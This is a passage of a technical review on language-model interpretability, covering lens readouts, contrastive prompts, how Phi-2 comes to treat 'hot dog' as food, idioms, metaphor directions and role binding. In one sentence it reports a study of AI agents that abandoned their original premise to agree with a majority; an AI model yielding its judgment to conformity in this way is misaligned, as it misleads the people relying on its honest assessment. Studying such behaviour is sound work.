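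A contrastive readout fits the assumption better because a bias that both prompts share cancels, but the prompts have to be well matched. Tuomi contrasted a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture, both ending in "dull". By layer 4, the readout listed "novels" and "literary" for the first and "seminar" and "attendees" for the second. When one sentence ended in "boring" instead, the difference vector was about ten times as long at layer 1, and word endings such as "ers" dominated the list until about layer 30. If a vector becomes ten times longer while the signal in it stays the same size, the signal's energy fraction falls by a factor of 100.

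### One name or four words

A concept can be as strong as a name and still not appear in the readout, because the threshold applies to each token separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each of two Phi-2 hidden states a concept accounts for 1.2% of the energy. In the first, all of that energy lies along the direction of one token, such as "France". In the second, the concept has no token of its own, and its energy is split equally among four perpendicular token directions, leaving 0.3% along each.

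| | Energy per token | Cosine | Unrelated tokens expected to rank higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.2% | 0.110 | 0 |
| Four tokens | 0.3% | 0.055 | about 135 |

The name ranks first, and none of the four words is in the top 100. The directions of related words often overlap, which raises each word's share. If each pair of the four had a cosine of 0.5, each word's share would be 0.75%, still below the threshold.

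If someone already knew which four words to check, they could add the words' scores. The signal would be four times as large while the random part only doubled, so the total would stand out as clearly as the name's score. Much of the threshold therefore comes from searching the whole vocabulary. A linear probe tests a single direction, and in Phi-2 an energy fraction of 0.35% is three standard deviations from chance for a direction fixed in advance. However, a probe needs labels, while Tuomi notes that the contrastive readout needs only the prompts.

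Reading further down the list of tokens also helps. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied AI agents that gave up their original premise to agree with a majority, and used the Jacobian lens to look for a concept connected with that premise. The main score for the concept's presence was 0.12 in one of four models and 0.00 in the other three when only the top 10 tokens counted, but between 0.21 and 0.70 when the top 500 counted. A longer list also lets in more accidental matches, so it needs a control. The premise-related concept ranked between 3 and 25 times higher than a control concept, depending on the model.

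If a token is missing from the top of a list, its energy fraction must therefore be below a bound that depends on the length of the list, but it isn't necessarily zero.

Oskin's related rule for negative results is to check that the test could have succeeded. One of Oskin's tests measured how much of a component lay in the space covered by the candidate tokens. Random directions already scored 0.665, which left so little room above chance that the test gave a null result for every component.

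Weak components can also affect the model's output. In the concept experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, the 16 token directions that largely determined which concept the model named each accounted for only about 0.4% of the variance on average.

### Why averaging helps

If one contrast is too noisy, several can be averaged. Suppose that N difference vectors all contain the same signal along a token, while their remainders are unrelated. The signal survives the averaging unchanged. The remainders partly cancel, so their length falls by a factor of √N and their energy by a factor of N. An energy fraction f becomes

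f(N) = N·f / (1 + (N − 1)·f)

Averaging N contrasts lowers the minimum energy fraction needed in a single contrast to roughly f*/N. In the invented example, each of the four words starts at 0.3%. Averaging three contrasts raises this to 0.895%, just above Phi-2's threshold, and averaging five raises it to 1.5%.

According to Tuomi, contrasts between names rarely need averaging, because two prompts that differ only in a person or a city differ in little else. Averaging helps most when a property tends to vary together with others. To isolate edibility, Tuomi contrasted "hot dog" with phrases such as "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog". Anger, size and being a pet each appear in only one contrast and partly cancel in the average, while edibility appears in all of them.

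In practice, averaging helps less than the formula suggests because the remainders are related. Every contrast contains the same "hot dog" state, including any part of it unrelated to food. In Phi-2, five such contrasts had pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.84. If they were equally long, averaging them would remove only 13–22% of the energy, compared with 80% for unrelated vectors, so a token's energy fraction would rise by a factor of at most about 1.3, not 5. Averaging lifted the food reading above the threshold in Pythia-1.4B but not in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

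### High on the list but below the threshold

A top rank doesn't guarantee strong alignment either. The score of a token is

score = (length of x) × (length of the token's row) × cosine

The energy fraction depends only on the cosine, but a token's rank also depends on the length of its row, so a token with a long row can outrank one that is better aligned. For example, "fried" tops Tuomi's list for "hot dog" at layer 5 of Phi-2 with an energy fraction of only 0.6%.

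The counting study *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* measured these lengths in Qwen3-8B. The rows for the digits 1 to 9 have an average length of 1.455, the average for the whole vocabulary is 1.638, and the space token's row has a length of 1.845. Suppose a vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.094 with a digit and 0.075 with the space. The digit's energy fraction is 0.88%, above the model's threshold of 0.61%, while the space's is 0.56%. The space still scores higher, at 0.138 compared with 0.137 for the digit.

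Garcia then made the digit rows longer without changing their directions. Before the change, the correct digit never ranked first in the whole vocabulary on a set of counting prompts. With rows three times as long, it ranked first on 26.5% of them, about the same as when the model could choose only among digits (26.8%). The longer rows let digits outrank spaces and line breaks but did not help the model pick the right digit.

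A concept's rank under the Jacobian lens is also a loose guide to how much of that concept the hidden state contains. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared this rank with the concept's coefficient in an approximation of the hidden state built from a few token directions. The two had a rank correlation of only 0.24, and the coefficient was exactly zero in 90.9% of cases.

### A clear count that the digits miss

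A signal can be easy for a probe to find even when almost none of its energy lies along the relevant token directions. Garcia gave Qwen3-8B passages mentioning several animals and asked how many of one kind there were. A probe trained on the average hidden state over the mentions predicted the count with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. The logit lens, applied to the same averages, did best at layer 21, where it ranked the correct number first among the numbers from 1 to 20 for 23.4% of 500 prompts. This is only slightly better than the 17% or so that always giving the same count would achieve, since the benchmark used six counts equally often.

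The position of the hidden state explains only part of this gap. A second probe, trained on the last position at layer 2, gave the right digit 96% of the time after rounding. The logit lens also did better at that position, but still peaked at 41.6%.

Garcia attributes the absence of digits to the direction of the count probe, which aligns with the number tokens little more than a random direction does. The cosine between the probe's direction and the number tokens averaged 0.016 in absolute value, compared with 0.013 for random directions. It never exceeded 0.032 at any layer, which corresponds to an energy fraction of 0.10%, a sixth of the model's threshold. A probe for the token that the model was about to output had a cosine of 0.115, or 1.3%, about twice the threshold, so the comparison could have detected alignment if the count had any. Averaging more examples wouldn't make the digits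 appear, because averaging only brings out alignment that exists.

Such a gap can arise because training moves each row of the unembedding towards the hidden states that usually come before its token. Digits mostly appear in dates, lists and similar places, so the average state before a "3" has little to do with counting. To test this, Garcia retrained the digit rows on sums such as "3+4=7" for 3,000 steps. The cosine between the digit rows and the count direction stayed at about 0.01, and counting accuracy fell from 24.5% to 18.0%. Retraining the rows on counting examples instead of sums raised the cosine from 0.007 to 0.028 and accuracy to 51.5%.

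The problem also lies outside the last matrix. Retraining its rows to choose among digits raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose a digit, but accuracy was 0% when it could write freely. Retraining part of the attention layers gave 83.1% accuracy in free writing, and the median rank of the correct digit at the last layer went from about 55,000 to 1.

The probe may partly rely on regularities in how the prompts were written, since it already had an R² of 0.977 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing. Shuffling the labels removed the effect, so the probe was not simply memorising examples. The cosines are low either way, but they are less surprising if the probe's direction is partly an artefact of the prompts.

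### Different words for the same distinction

Even when a signal appears, the words in the list may depend more on the particular network than on the meaning. Tuomi tested this on five copies of Pythia-410M with the same architecture, vocabulary and training data but different random starting weights. Each copy processed four pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differed in sentiment, temperature, time or nationality. For example, one pair ended in "it felt extremely hot" and "it felt extremely cold".

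Two copies typically shared only one or two of their top ten tokens. The average overlap, measured as shared tokens divided by all the tokens in the two lists, was 0.08. For nationality, the words were at least related. Three copies returned "Alger" and "France", and the others returned "Alger" with "Québec" or "Belgium". For sentiment, one copy returned "aug" and another "tail".

Tuomi also chose words in advance and tested whether the contrast raised the scores of words for the concept above those of words for its opposite. It did in all 20 combinations of copy and contrast, although the tokens closest to the contrast differed between models.

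Tuomi concludes that the words are specific to the individual network. Chance may add to the differences. Pythia-410M, with a width of 1,024, has a threshold of about 2.2%, more than twice Phi-2's, so some of the fragments may be accidental matches, which would differ from copy to copy anyway. Comparing chosen words avoids this problem because it doesn't search the vocabulary. For the same reason, Tuomi recommends confirming a distinction with such a comparison, or by intervening on the model, rather than relying on the top-ranked words.

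Even within one network, the words a readout returns can change with the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* compared a lens fitted on English text with one fitted on Chinese text, and the two returned words in different languages for the same hidden states. The method then broke the unembedding into a smaller set of recurring directions, using only its weights. On 77 of 80 prompts, the same direction contributed most under both lenses.

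## How does a model come to treat "hot dog" as food?

Tuomi traced how Phi-2 arrives at the food meaning of "The hot dog was" by taking a contrastive readout against "The cold dog was" at every token in each of the model's 32 layers. The prompts differ only in their second word, so any difference at "dog" or "was" must come from that word.

The table lists some of the resulting words, with tokens that "hot dog" favours on the food side and tokens that "cold dog" favours on the animal side.

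| Position and side | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", food side | hot, molten | fried | flavor | vendor, stand |
| "dog", animal side | – | Breed | – | whine, Paw |
| "was", food side | hot, fiery | boiled | tast | tast, charred |
| "was", animal side | – | – | euth, Paw | grooming, shudder |

Each column shows the state entering that layer, counting from zero, so the column for layer 5 shows the state after layer 4. "Tast" and "euth" begin words such as "tasty" and "euthanize". At first the two prompts differ only in temperature. Food words appear within five layers, but the states for the animal prompt stay mostly unreadable until much later.

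### From "hot" to "dog" to "was"

In Tuomi's account, attention in layer 0 copies information about "hot" to the position of "dog", so one layer later the difference between the two prompts at that position decodes to "hot" and "molten". The MLP in layer 4 then produces the compound meaning. Its output at "dog" differs between the two prompts by a vector of length 20.0, compared with 3.8 for attention in the same layer, and "fried" appears in the MLP's output but not in attention's. Hundreds of neurons contribute to this change. The ten that contribute most towards food account for only about 10% of the total effect, and some neurons contribute by lowering the scores of words like "dogs" and "puppies".

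Attention then carries the result to "was", where the model predicts the next word. Tuomi points to head 19 in layer 5. At "was", this head puts 91% of its attention on "dog" in the hot-dog prompt and 74% in the cold-dog prompt. Its output reads as "cooked" and "eaten".

To test this route, Tuomi replaced one hidden state in the hot-dog run with the matching state from the cold-dog run and let Phi-2 continue. Each cell in the table gives the food probability (the total probability that the next token is a food word), followed by the continuation. A dash marks a combination that Tuomi doesn't report. With nothing replaced, Phi-2 continues with "too spicy for the child". The food probability is only 0.16 in this case because the most likely next words, "too" and "more", fit both a sausage and a pet.

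| Layer | State at "hot" replaced | State at "dog" replaced | State at "was" replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13, "too hot to eat" | 0.00, "panting heavily" | 0.16, "more expensive than the hamburger" |
| 8 | – | 0.02, "more appealing to the children" | – |
| 12 | – | – | 0.06, "placed in the oven to cook" |
| 20 | – | 0.13, "too spicy for the little girl" | 0.00, "shivering in the cold weather" |

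By layer 2, the state at "hot" hardly matters because the state at "dog" already contains the information. Replacing the state at "dog" in early layers makes the model treat the hot dog as an animal, but replacing it at layer 20 does almost nothing. Replacing the state at "was" does almost nothing in early layers but has this effect at layer 20. The meaning has therefore moved from "dog" to "was" between the early layers and layer 20.

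These patches are stronger evidence for the route than for the role of head 19. Replacing "dog" at layer 8, after head 19 has already read from it, still cuts the food probability from 0.16 to 0.02, so later layers must also take information from "dog". The patches replaced whole hidden states, not the output of head 19 alone, so the evidence for that head's role is its attention weights and readout. Tuomi treats the patching as a qualitative trace, partly because later layers can compensate for a change and hide its effect.

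### Edible, and not a pet

The two prompts differ in more than edibility. To find out which differences matter, Tuomi built three axes from other nouns in the frame "The X was". The edibility axis is the average state for foods such as steak and burgers minus the average for objects such as rocks and chairs. The petness axis uses puppies and kittens minus the same objects. The temperature axis uses "hot" minus "cold" in front of neutral nouns such as soup and coffee. At layer 20, the hot-dog state is 21 higher than the cold-dog state on edibility, 15 higher on temperature, and 20 lower on petness.

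Tuomi then moved the cold-dog state towards the hot-dog state along one or more axes and measured the food fraction, which is the probability of food words divided by the combined probability of food and animal words. The fraction is 0.00 for the cold dog, and applying the full difference raises it to 1.00.

| Layer | More edible | Less pet-like | Temperature | More edible and less pet-like | All three |
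|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Temperature makes up a large part of the difference but does not affect the choice between food and animal, which makes sense because a cold hot dog is still food. The amount of a concept in a hidden state therefore does not reliably show whether the model uses that concept for a particular prediction.

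At layer 20, edibility and petness together account for nearly all of the model's treatment of "hot dog" as food, though each has little effect alone. Tuomi describes the boundary between food and animal as a diagonal line in the plane of the two axes, with food on the side where edibility is high and petness is low.

Simple addition could produce these numbers, although they look like the result of a rule that requires both more edibility and less petness. Evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, ln(f / (1 − f)), where f is the food fraction. Raising edibility alone gives −3.5, lowering petness alone gives −4.6, and doing both gives +3.9. If the two effects add, raising edibility adds 8.5, lowering petness adds 7.4, and the unchanged cold-dog state starts at −12.0. That starting value is a food fraction of about six in a million, which rounds to the 0.00 that Tuomi found. But a starting fraction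 of 0.004 would also round to 0.00. In that case, adding the two separate effects would give a food fraction of only 0.07, so the model would have to do more than add the effects of edibility and petness.

If the effects add, one diagonal direction carries the whole distinction at layer 20, although describing it takes two words. If they don't, the later layers compute something from the combination that neither axis contains. Reporting the starting fraction to more decimal places would help determine which is true.

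The edibility and petness axes also overlap, with a cosine of 0.37, probably in part because both subtract the same set of objects. Pushing a state along a chosen direction can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, a risk that Tuomi acknowledges. The test uses only one pair of prompts in one model.

### What makes a contrast fair

Subtraction cancels only what two prompts share, so poorly matched pairs give misleading words. The prompts should have the same number of tokens and, ideally, begin with the same few words. In Phi-2, the norm of the first token's hidden state is about twenty times that of the others (941 compared with about 45 at layer 8), so a small mismatch in that state can distort the whole difference.

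Tuomi demonstrated this by changing a single capital letter. With "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", the best food word at layer 20 had rank 3 (rank 0 is the top). When only the second prompt was changed to "the cold dog was", the best food word fell to rank 12, and "sold" and "more" ranked highest. When both prompts began with "My grandmother said that", a food word ranked first. All three versions gave clear food words by layer 24, so the effect was limited to the middle layers.

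The token at the position being read should also match, as the "dull" and "boring" example showed, but an earlier word can differ. Tuomi compared "The steep bank was" with "The closed bank was" at the word "bank" and got "slopes" and "erosion" for the first and "branch" and "doors" for the second.

The two prompts should also predict the same next token. Phi-2 predicts "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". That shared prediction cancels out, and the late layers show "capitals" and "city" for the first prompt and "denomination" and "devalue" for the second. One token later, after "is", the predicted words differ, and the readout gives candidate answers instead, with "Tokyo", "London" and "Paris" for the first prompt and "yen", "dollar" and "yuan" for the second. Both results are useful, but only the first shows what the model has stored about the question before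 it answers.

The hot-dog contrast doesn't meet this last requirement at "was", where Phi-2 predicts words like "cooked" after one prompt and "shivering" after the other. Some of the food vocabulary there comes from the model predicting its next word.

When no good partner prompt exists, one can subtract an average over ordinary text instead. Tuomi took the state for "My grandmother said that the hot dog was" and subtracted the average state of 100 English sentences with the same number of tokens. Food words appeared only from layer 24 onward, because the average cancels less than a matched prompt does.

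### Food without a food word

The strength of the signal supports the suspicion about "was". At that token, "delicious" has an energy fraction of 1.9% by layer 24, about twice Phi-2's visibility threshold of 0.89%. The food words stay below 0.7% in layers 10 to 16, and "fried" reaches only 0.6% at "dog", where the compound meaning first forms. The readout is therefore clearer where Phi-2 is about to write about food than where it first represents the hot dog as food.

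Tuomi repeated the comparison on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose attention layers and MLPs differ in design. In all three models, food words eventually appear at "was", but the results differ at "dog". The ranks below are for the highest-ranked food word, where 0 is the top rank.

| | Phi-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where food reaches "was" | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| Rank at "dog", one contrast | 0 | 17 | 60 |
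| Rank at "dog", average of five contrasts | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Probe's probability of food, "hot dog" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Probe's probability of food, "cold dog" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The last two rows come from a linear probe that Tuomi trained on the hidden states of obvious foods, such as steak and bacon, and obvious animals, such as poodles and rabbits. From the hidden state of "dog" in the two prompts, the probe classified the hot dog as food and the cold dog as an animal with near certainty in every model. In Qwen, a single direction separates the two meanings almost perfectly, although the signal doesn't clearly correspond to any word in the vocabulary, since the best food word stays outside the top ten even after averaging.

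The probe's perfect accuracy on its training categories means little, since steaks and poodles differ in many ways. The stronger evidence is that it gave opposite answers for the same token, "dog", depending on the word before it. But this is one test phrase, and Tuomi didn't patch Pythia or Qwen to check whether they use the distinction. Qwen behaves as the probe suggests, continuing the hot dog prompt with "a popular food item" and the cold dog prompt with "barking at the moon". Pythia's continuations, "a hit" and "still there, and still there", don't show whether it uses the distinction.

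The case study comes from one author, who wrote the prompts by hand and selected the clearest examples from several hundred readings. The largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models. The broad outline is more credible than the details because other researchers, using different methods, have found similar routes for idioms.

### Idioms take a similar route

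"A piece of cake" can mean that something is easy, which neither "piece" nor "cake" suggests. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) compared the hidden states at the end of "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy" in Gemma 2 2B. By layer 4, their cosine similarity was about 0.6, while close variants such as "That was a slice of cake" stayed below 0.45. Gomes then replaced parts of the computation with their values from such variants to find which parts the figurative meaning depended on. Across eight idioms, the important attention between words took place mostly in layers 0 to 2. In the cake example, the figurative meaning followed in layers 3 and 4, and nearly all of the computation that mattered happened at the idiom's last word.

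Head 0 of layer 2 contributed to six of the eight idioms, but it uses a different direction for each one. Gomes checked how strongly this head matches particular words with each other. "Bucket" matched "kicked" with a score of 72, and "sack" matched "hit" with a score of 81, but "sack" matched "kicked" with a score of only 14. Looking for one "idiom direction" in the head's matching would therefore fail.

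Oh et al. (2025) tested 245 idioms in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*. They used prompts such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where "old" fits the figurative meaning (dying) and "angry" fits the literal one. In Llama-3.2-1B, they replaced the output of attention or of the MLP at the idiom's words with its average over all the idioms. Doing this in the first few layers made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. Replacing the attention output in layer 1 lowered the figurative probability by 0.30 and raised the literal one by 0.16. From layer 4 on, the same intervention had almost no effect.

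The figurative meaning then appears at "because", the word after the idiom, much as the food meaning moves to "was". The literal meaning also persists. When Oh and colleagues changed the idiom's hidden states but kept the original state at "because", the literal continuations lost the most. They conclude that the literal meaning reaches the final prediction mainly by a direct route from the idiom's words. They found the same two routes in three other models.

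Attention and the MLP play the same roles when a model joins the pieces of a split word. Busigin and Pinter also tested whether the MLP's contribution is all-or-nothing. When they scaled the output of the layer-1 MLP in Llama-2-7B from zero to its normal strength, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. If the MLP handles "hot dog" in the same way, its output probably also grows gradually with the evidence, though the two cases may differ.

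"Hot dog" and "kick the bucket" are fixed expressions that appear many times in a model's training data. Recognising them may be more like recalling a long word than working out the meaning of a new phrase.

### Is there a direction for metaphor?

Metaphors such as "a cold reception" are more flexible than idioms, and a model could mark them all with one "figurative" direction. Tuomi looked for such a direction using four adjectives, each in a literal and a metaphorical prompt. For "cold", the literal prompt was "The ice in the bucket was extremely cold. The temperature was", and the metaphorical one was "The reception at the party was extremely cold. The atmosphere was". The metaphorical sides gave different words for each adjective.

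| Adjective | Literal side | Metaphorical side |
|---|---|---|
| cold | Celsius, Fahrenheit | tense, mood |
| sharp | blade, stainless | sarcastic, condescending |
| bright | blinding, intensity | gifted, grades |
| heavy | load, exert | gloomy, bleak |

Tuomi then took the difference between the two uses of each adjective as a direction. The direction for "cold" also worked on new sentences. When Tuomi built it from three sentence pairs and added it to a fourth, the readout changed from a chilly atmosphere to one "below freezing".

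Adding the "cold" direction to a sentence about a sharp tone made Phi-2 continue "The tone was" with "below zero". The "sharp" direction similarly turned a cold atmosphere into one that was "sharp and unwelcoming". Each direction introduced its own subject matter. If all four directions marked literalness, the "cold" direction would have made the sharpness literal. Tuomi concludes that there is no single figurativity feature in these cases, only separate mappings from one domain to another, such as from temperature to emotion. The "cold" and "heavy" directions, which both map onto emotion, have a cosine of 0.58, while the "bright" direction, which maps onto intelligence, has cosines of only 0.03 to 0.14 with the others.

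The injection test can't rule out a weaker shared component, though. Tuomi added the directions at three times their natural strength, at which the temperature content of "cold" could easily mask any general literalness. All six cosines between the four directions are positive and average 0.24, whereas cosines between unrelated directions in Phi-2's space would typically differ from zero by about 0.02. The shared component could be figurativity, or it could reflect that most of the literal prompts describe objects and the metaphorical ones describe people, moods and social occasions.

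Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, did find a more general signal. They showed models four labelled examples and then asked whether a new sentence, such as "The wit is dry" or "The skin is dry", was metaphoric or literal. Patching showed that the full stop at the end of the sentence had a strong influence on the answer. At that position, they trained a small subspace to control the label. With R a matrix whose 16 columns span the subspace and μ the average state for the opposite label, the intervention is

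h′ = h − RRᵀh + RRᵀμ

This replaces the part of h inside the subspace with the part that belongs to the other label and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. It flipped the model's answer on 79% of unseen examples in Llama-3.1-8B and 81% in Gemma-2-9B. The directions were somewhat consistent across different sets of metaphors, and pushing states along them also made the models explain adjectives in a more metaphorical sense.

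The two results need not conflict. Li and colleagues asked the models to classify metaphors, so the models had to give different kinds of metaphor the same label, whereas Phi-2 only had to continue a text. Similarly, Sonnet 4.5 showed number words for the width of a line only when asked for the width. A 16-dimensional subspace can hold several separate mappings, so using it to control the label doesn't show that one direction is enough. A fairer test of Tuomi's claim would apply the subspace to the same sentences without asking for a label.

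### Phrases that are not in the dictionary

Most phrases are neither idioms nor metaphors. A model can meet "annual music festival" without ever having seen it before, so its vector must come largely from the parts. In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) tested how well a phrase's vector r(x) can be predicted from the vectors of its two halves, r(a) and r(b):

r(x) ≈ α₁ · r(a) + α₂ · r(b) + β

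Here α₁ and α₂ are numbers and β is a fixed vector, all fitted to the data. On 823,000 phrases and four older models, including BERT and GPT-2, this formula generally predicted better than plain addition or a small neural network. The right half usually had the larger weight. In BERT, its weight was 20, compared with 12 for the left half.

If the formula captured compositional meaning, it should work well for "population growth" and badly for "gravy train". Liu and Neubig partly expected this pattern, but when they collected human ratings for about a thousand phrases, the highest correlation between the ratings and the formula's accuracy was 0.19. The model also differed from people on some phrases. People judged "noble gas" to be mostly about gas, while RoBERTa's vector for it was closer to "noble". A phrase's vector can be predictable from its parts even if the model hasn't combined them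 as a person would.

A compound's vector is easier to predict from its parts in newer models. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. For 8,956 English compounds, adding the vectors of the two parts gave an average cosine with the compound's own vector of 0.85 in the Google and Mistral models and 0.61 in OpenAI's. A fitted linear formula raised the averages to 0.92 for Google, 0.91 for Mistral and 0.77 for OpenAI. The results were just as good for invented compounds such as "zoodough", so the models can't have learned each compound separately.

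These averages don't rule out that "hot dog" has a meaning its parts lack. A cosine of 0.85 means that about 28% of the compound vector's energy (1 − 0.85²) lies outside the direction of the sum. In Phi-2, an energy fraction of 1.9% along one token was enough to put "delicious" well above the threshold. An embedding could therefore look highly compositional and still contain enough to mark the compound as food. The comparison is rough, because the embeddings behind the averages come from different models and summarise whole texts.

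Older models match human judgments less closely. In *Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics*, Miletić, Schmid and Schulte im Walde (2025) used similarities between hidden states to predict how much each part contributes to the meaning of 868 German compounds. The best correlations with expert ratings were 0.33 for the first part and 0.43 for the second, both from early layers (4 and 1). A simpler method that counts which words occur together had reached 0.49 and 0.59 on the same compounds.

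Joshi (2025), in *The 'aftermath' of compounds*, concludes that BERT reflects human ratings of English compounds better than GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's scores fall closer to the human range. However, human ratings of a compound's transparency correlated at 0.73 with the predictability of its meaning, compared with 0.31 for GloVe's scores and 0.10 for BERT's, so GloVe is closer to the human pattern on that measure.

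These studies all measure similarity, which doesn't show at which point a model needs the combined meaning. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) instead intervened by merging the hidden states of all tokens in a word or phrase into one state at a chosen layer. They then let the model finish its task, such as naming a word from its definition. If the model had already combined the tokens into a stable unit by that layer, merging them should do little harm to its performance.

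Merging did the most harm early in the model. In Llama-3-8B, averaging the pieces of each word lowered accuracy by 25% at the very start, 6% a quarter of the way through, and 2% at the end. The pattern was less consistent in Gemma-2B, where accuracy fell by 16% at a quarter of the model's depth and 31% at three quarters. Merging whole phrases was generally more disruptive than merging words. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models spread composition over many layers and delay combining tokens as long as possible, which they call deferred integration. They attribute this to training, which rewards only the prediction after the last layer, so earlier layers can keep tokens separate and leave the combining to later ones.

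Merging also shortens the sequence and creates unusual states, so some of the drop in accuracy might have nothing to do with meaning. Aljaafari and colleagues tested this by grouping tokens at random. In Llama-3-3B, at a quarter of the model's depth, accuracy was 39% with random groups and 69% when tokens were grouped into real words. Word boundaries therefore matter to the model, but this doesn't show that all of the remaining drop comes from unfinished composition. When the researchers kept only the last token of each word in Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell by 95% at a quarter of the model's depth. Most common English words are a single token, which this step leaves unchanged, so the drop probably reflects some other kind of disruption as well.

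Deferred integration is compatible with the early layers that Tuomi, Gomes, and Oh and colleagues all identified, because a model can recognise a stored expression in its first few layers and still leave the individual tokens in place for later layers to use. The literal route that Oh and colleagues found depends on this, and so does the lasting effect of "dog" at layer 8 in Phi-2. A method that replaces a phrase with one vector, however accurate, would remove information that later layers still use.

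## Why can a list of active concepts not say who did what to whom?

Unlike the words in "hot dog", the words in "cats chase dogs" keep their usual meanings when combined. Their order only determines which animal does the chasing, so a list of active concepts would be the same for "dogs chase cats".

Vectors have the same problem if a model simply adds them. Suppose that hidden states had two numbers, with "cats" at (2, 1), "chase" at (1, 1) and "dogs" at (0, 3). Then

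cats + chase + dogs = (2, 1) + (1, 1) + (0, 3) = (3, 5)

dogs + chase + cats = (0, 3) + (1, 1) + (2, 1) = (3, 5)

No lens, probe or later layer could distinguish the sentences, because both produce the same vector. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A system has to mark which item fills which role, and a sum of items doesn't mark the roles. The problem arises wherever order matters, as in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

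Language models do distinguish such sentences, so their hidden states must contain more than a sum of word vectors. A token readout loses this extra information, because it ranks words by strength and a word's rank doesn't indicate its role. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their lens. If the lens returns "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader learns that the three concepts are present, "but not how they are bound together". They think it plausible that the model assigns roles to its concepts or combines them into relations, neither of which a flat list can show.

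A reader could recover some order by applying the lens at every position, but this is mostly the order of words in the text, which the reader can already see. Word order also isn't the same as role, since "dogs" comes first in "dogs are chased by cats" but the cats do the chasing. A concept the text doesn't mention, such as "spider", has no position of its own, and several such concepts can share one hidden state.

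### A separate direction for each word in each role

A model could avoid the problem by having one direction for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". The two sentences would then add up different vectors, so their sums would differ.

The difficulty is that this scheme needs a direction for every combination of word and role, whereas storing words and roles separately takes only one vector per word and one per role. Zhang and McCoy trained small networks on sequences of six numbers from a vocabulary of 20, for which the first scheme needs 120 directions and the second needs 26 vectors. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 20 grammatical roles, the first would need about a million directions and the second 50,277 vectors. Zhang and McCoy consider the number of directions needed for natural language hopelessly large.

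A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so the number needed doesn't by itself rule out a separate direction for each concept in each role. Learning them is the bigger problem. If a model learned each direction separately, what it learned about "cats as subject" wouldn't help with "cats as object", and a rare word would have no direction for an unusual role until it appeared in that role in training.

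If a rule computed each pair's direction from a word vector and a role vector, the model would only need to learn those vectors, not a separate direction for every pair. Each pair would still have its own direction, which a probe could find. The disagreement is therefore about whether the directions follow a rule, not whether they exist.

### Multiplying words by roles

In the late 1980s, Paul Smolensky proposed a rule for binding words to roles, called the tensor product representation. It gives each word and each role a vector. It binds a word to a role by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, which produces a grid. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the sentence.

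The vectors for "cats" and "dogs" are still (2, 1) and (0, 3). The subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). The example omits the verb because it would need a third role and longer role vectors. For "cats" as subject, the first row of the grid is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0) and the second is 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0).

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats as subject | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
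| dogs as object | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| **Sum for "cats chase dogs"** | **(2, 0)** | **(4, 3)** |
| dogs as subject | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| cats as object | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| **Sum for "dogs chase cats"** | **(2, 2)** | **(4, 1)** |

The two sentences now have different grids. To recover the subject, one multiplies each row by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. That vector is (1, −1), since (1, 0) · (1, −1) = 1 and (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. For "cats chase dogs", this gives

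first row: 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2

second row: 4 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 1

The result, (2, 1), is the vector for "cats". The same step on "dogs chase cats" gives (0, 3), the vector for "dogs". Using the vector for the object, (0, 1), instead gives "dogs" for the first sentence and "cats" for the second. This operation, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

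The grids also show what a list of concepts leaves out. The first column of both sums is (2, 4), which is "cats" plus "dogs". A linear readout that scores each word the same in either role can use only that column, so it returns the same words for both sentences. The sums differ only in the second column, which is (0, 3) for one sentence and (2, 1) for the other.

A hidden state is a list rather than a grid, so the version that researchers fit to real models writes the grid out as a list x, multiplies it by a matrix M and adds a fixed vector b:

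h = M · x + b

This stretches and rotates the space, so the roles are no longer in one visible column. Unbinding is still linear, though, which may explain why linear probes work. Zhang and McCoy fitted one such representation to sentences like "the actor will see the chef" in three language models and three embedding models. From each fit, they calculated probes for the subject, verb and object, and these largely matched the accuracy of probes trained separately on labels. A probe for "the subject is an actor" and one for "the object is an actor" may therefore rely on the same vector for "actor".

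### Replacing a model's states with a formula

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, tested whether networks develop this structure on their own. Their method, DISCOVER, has four steps.

1. Choose the words and roles that each input is supposed to contain.
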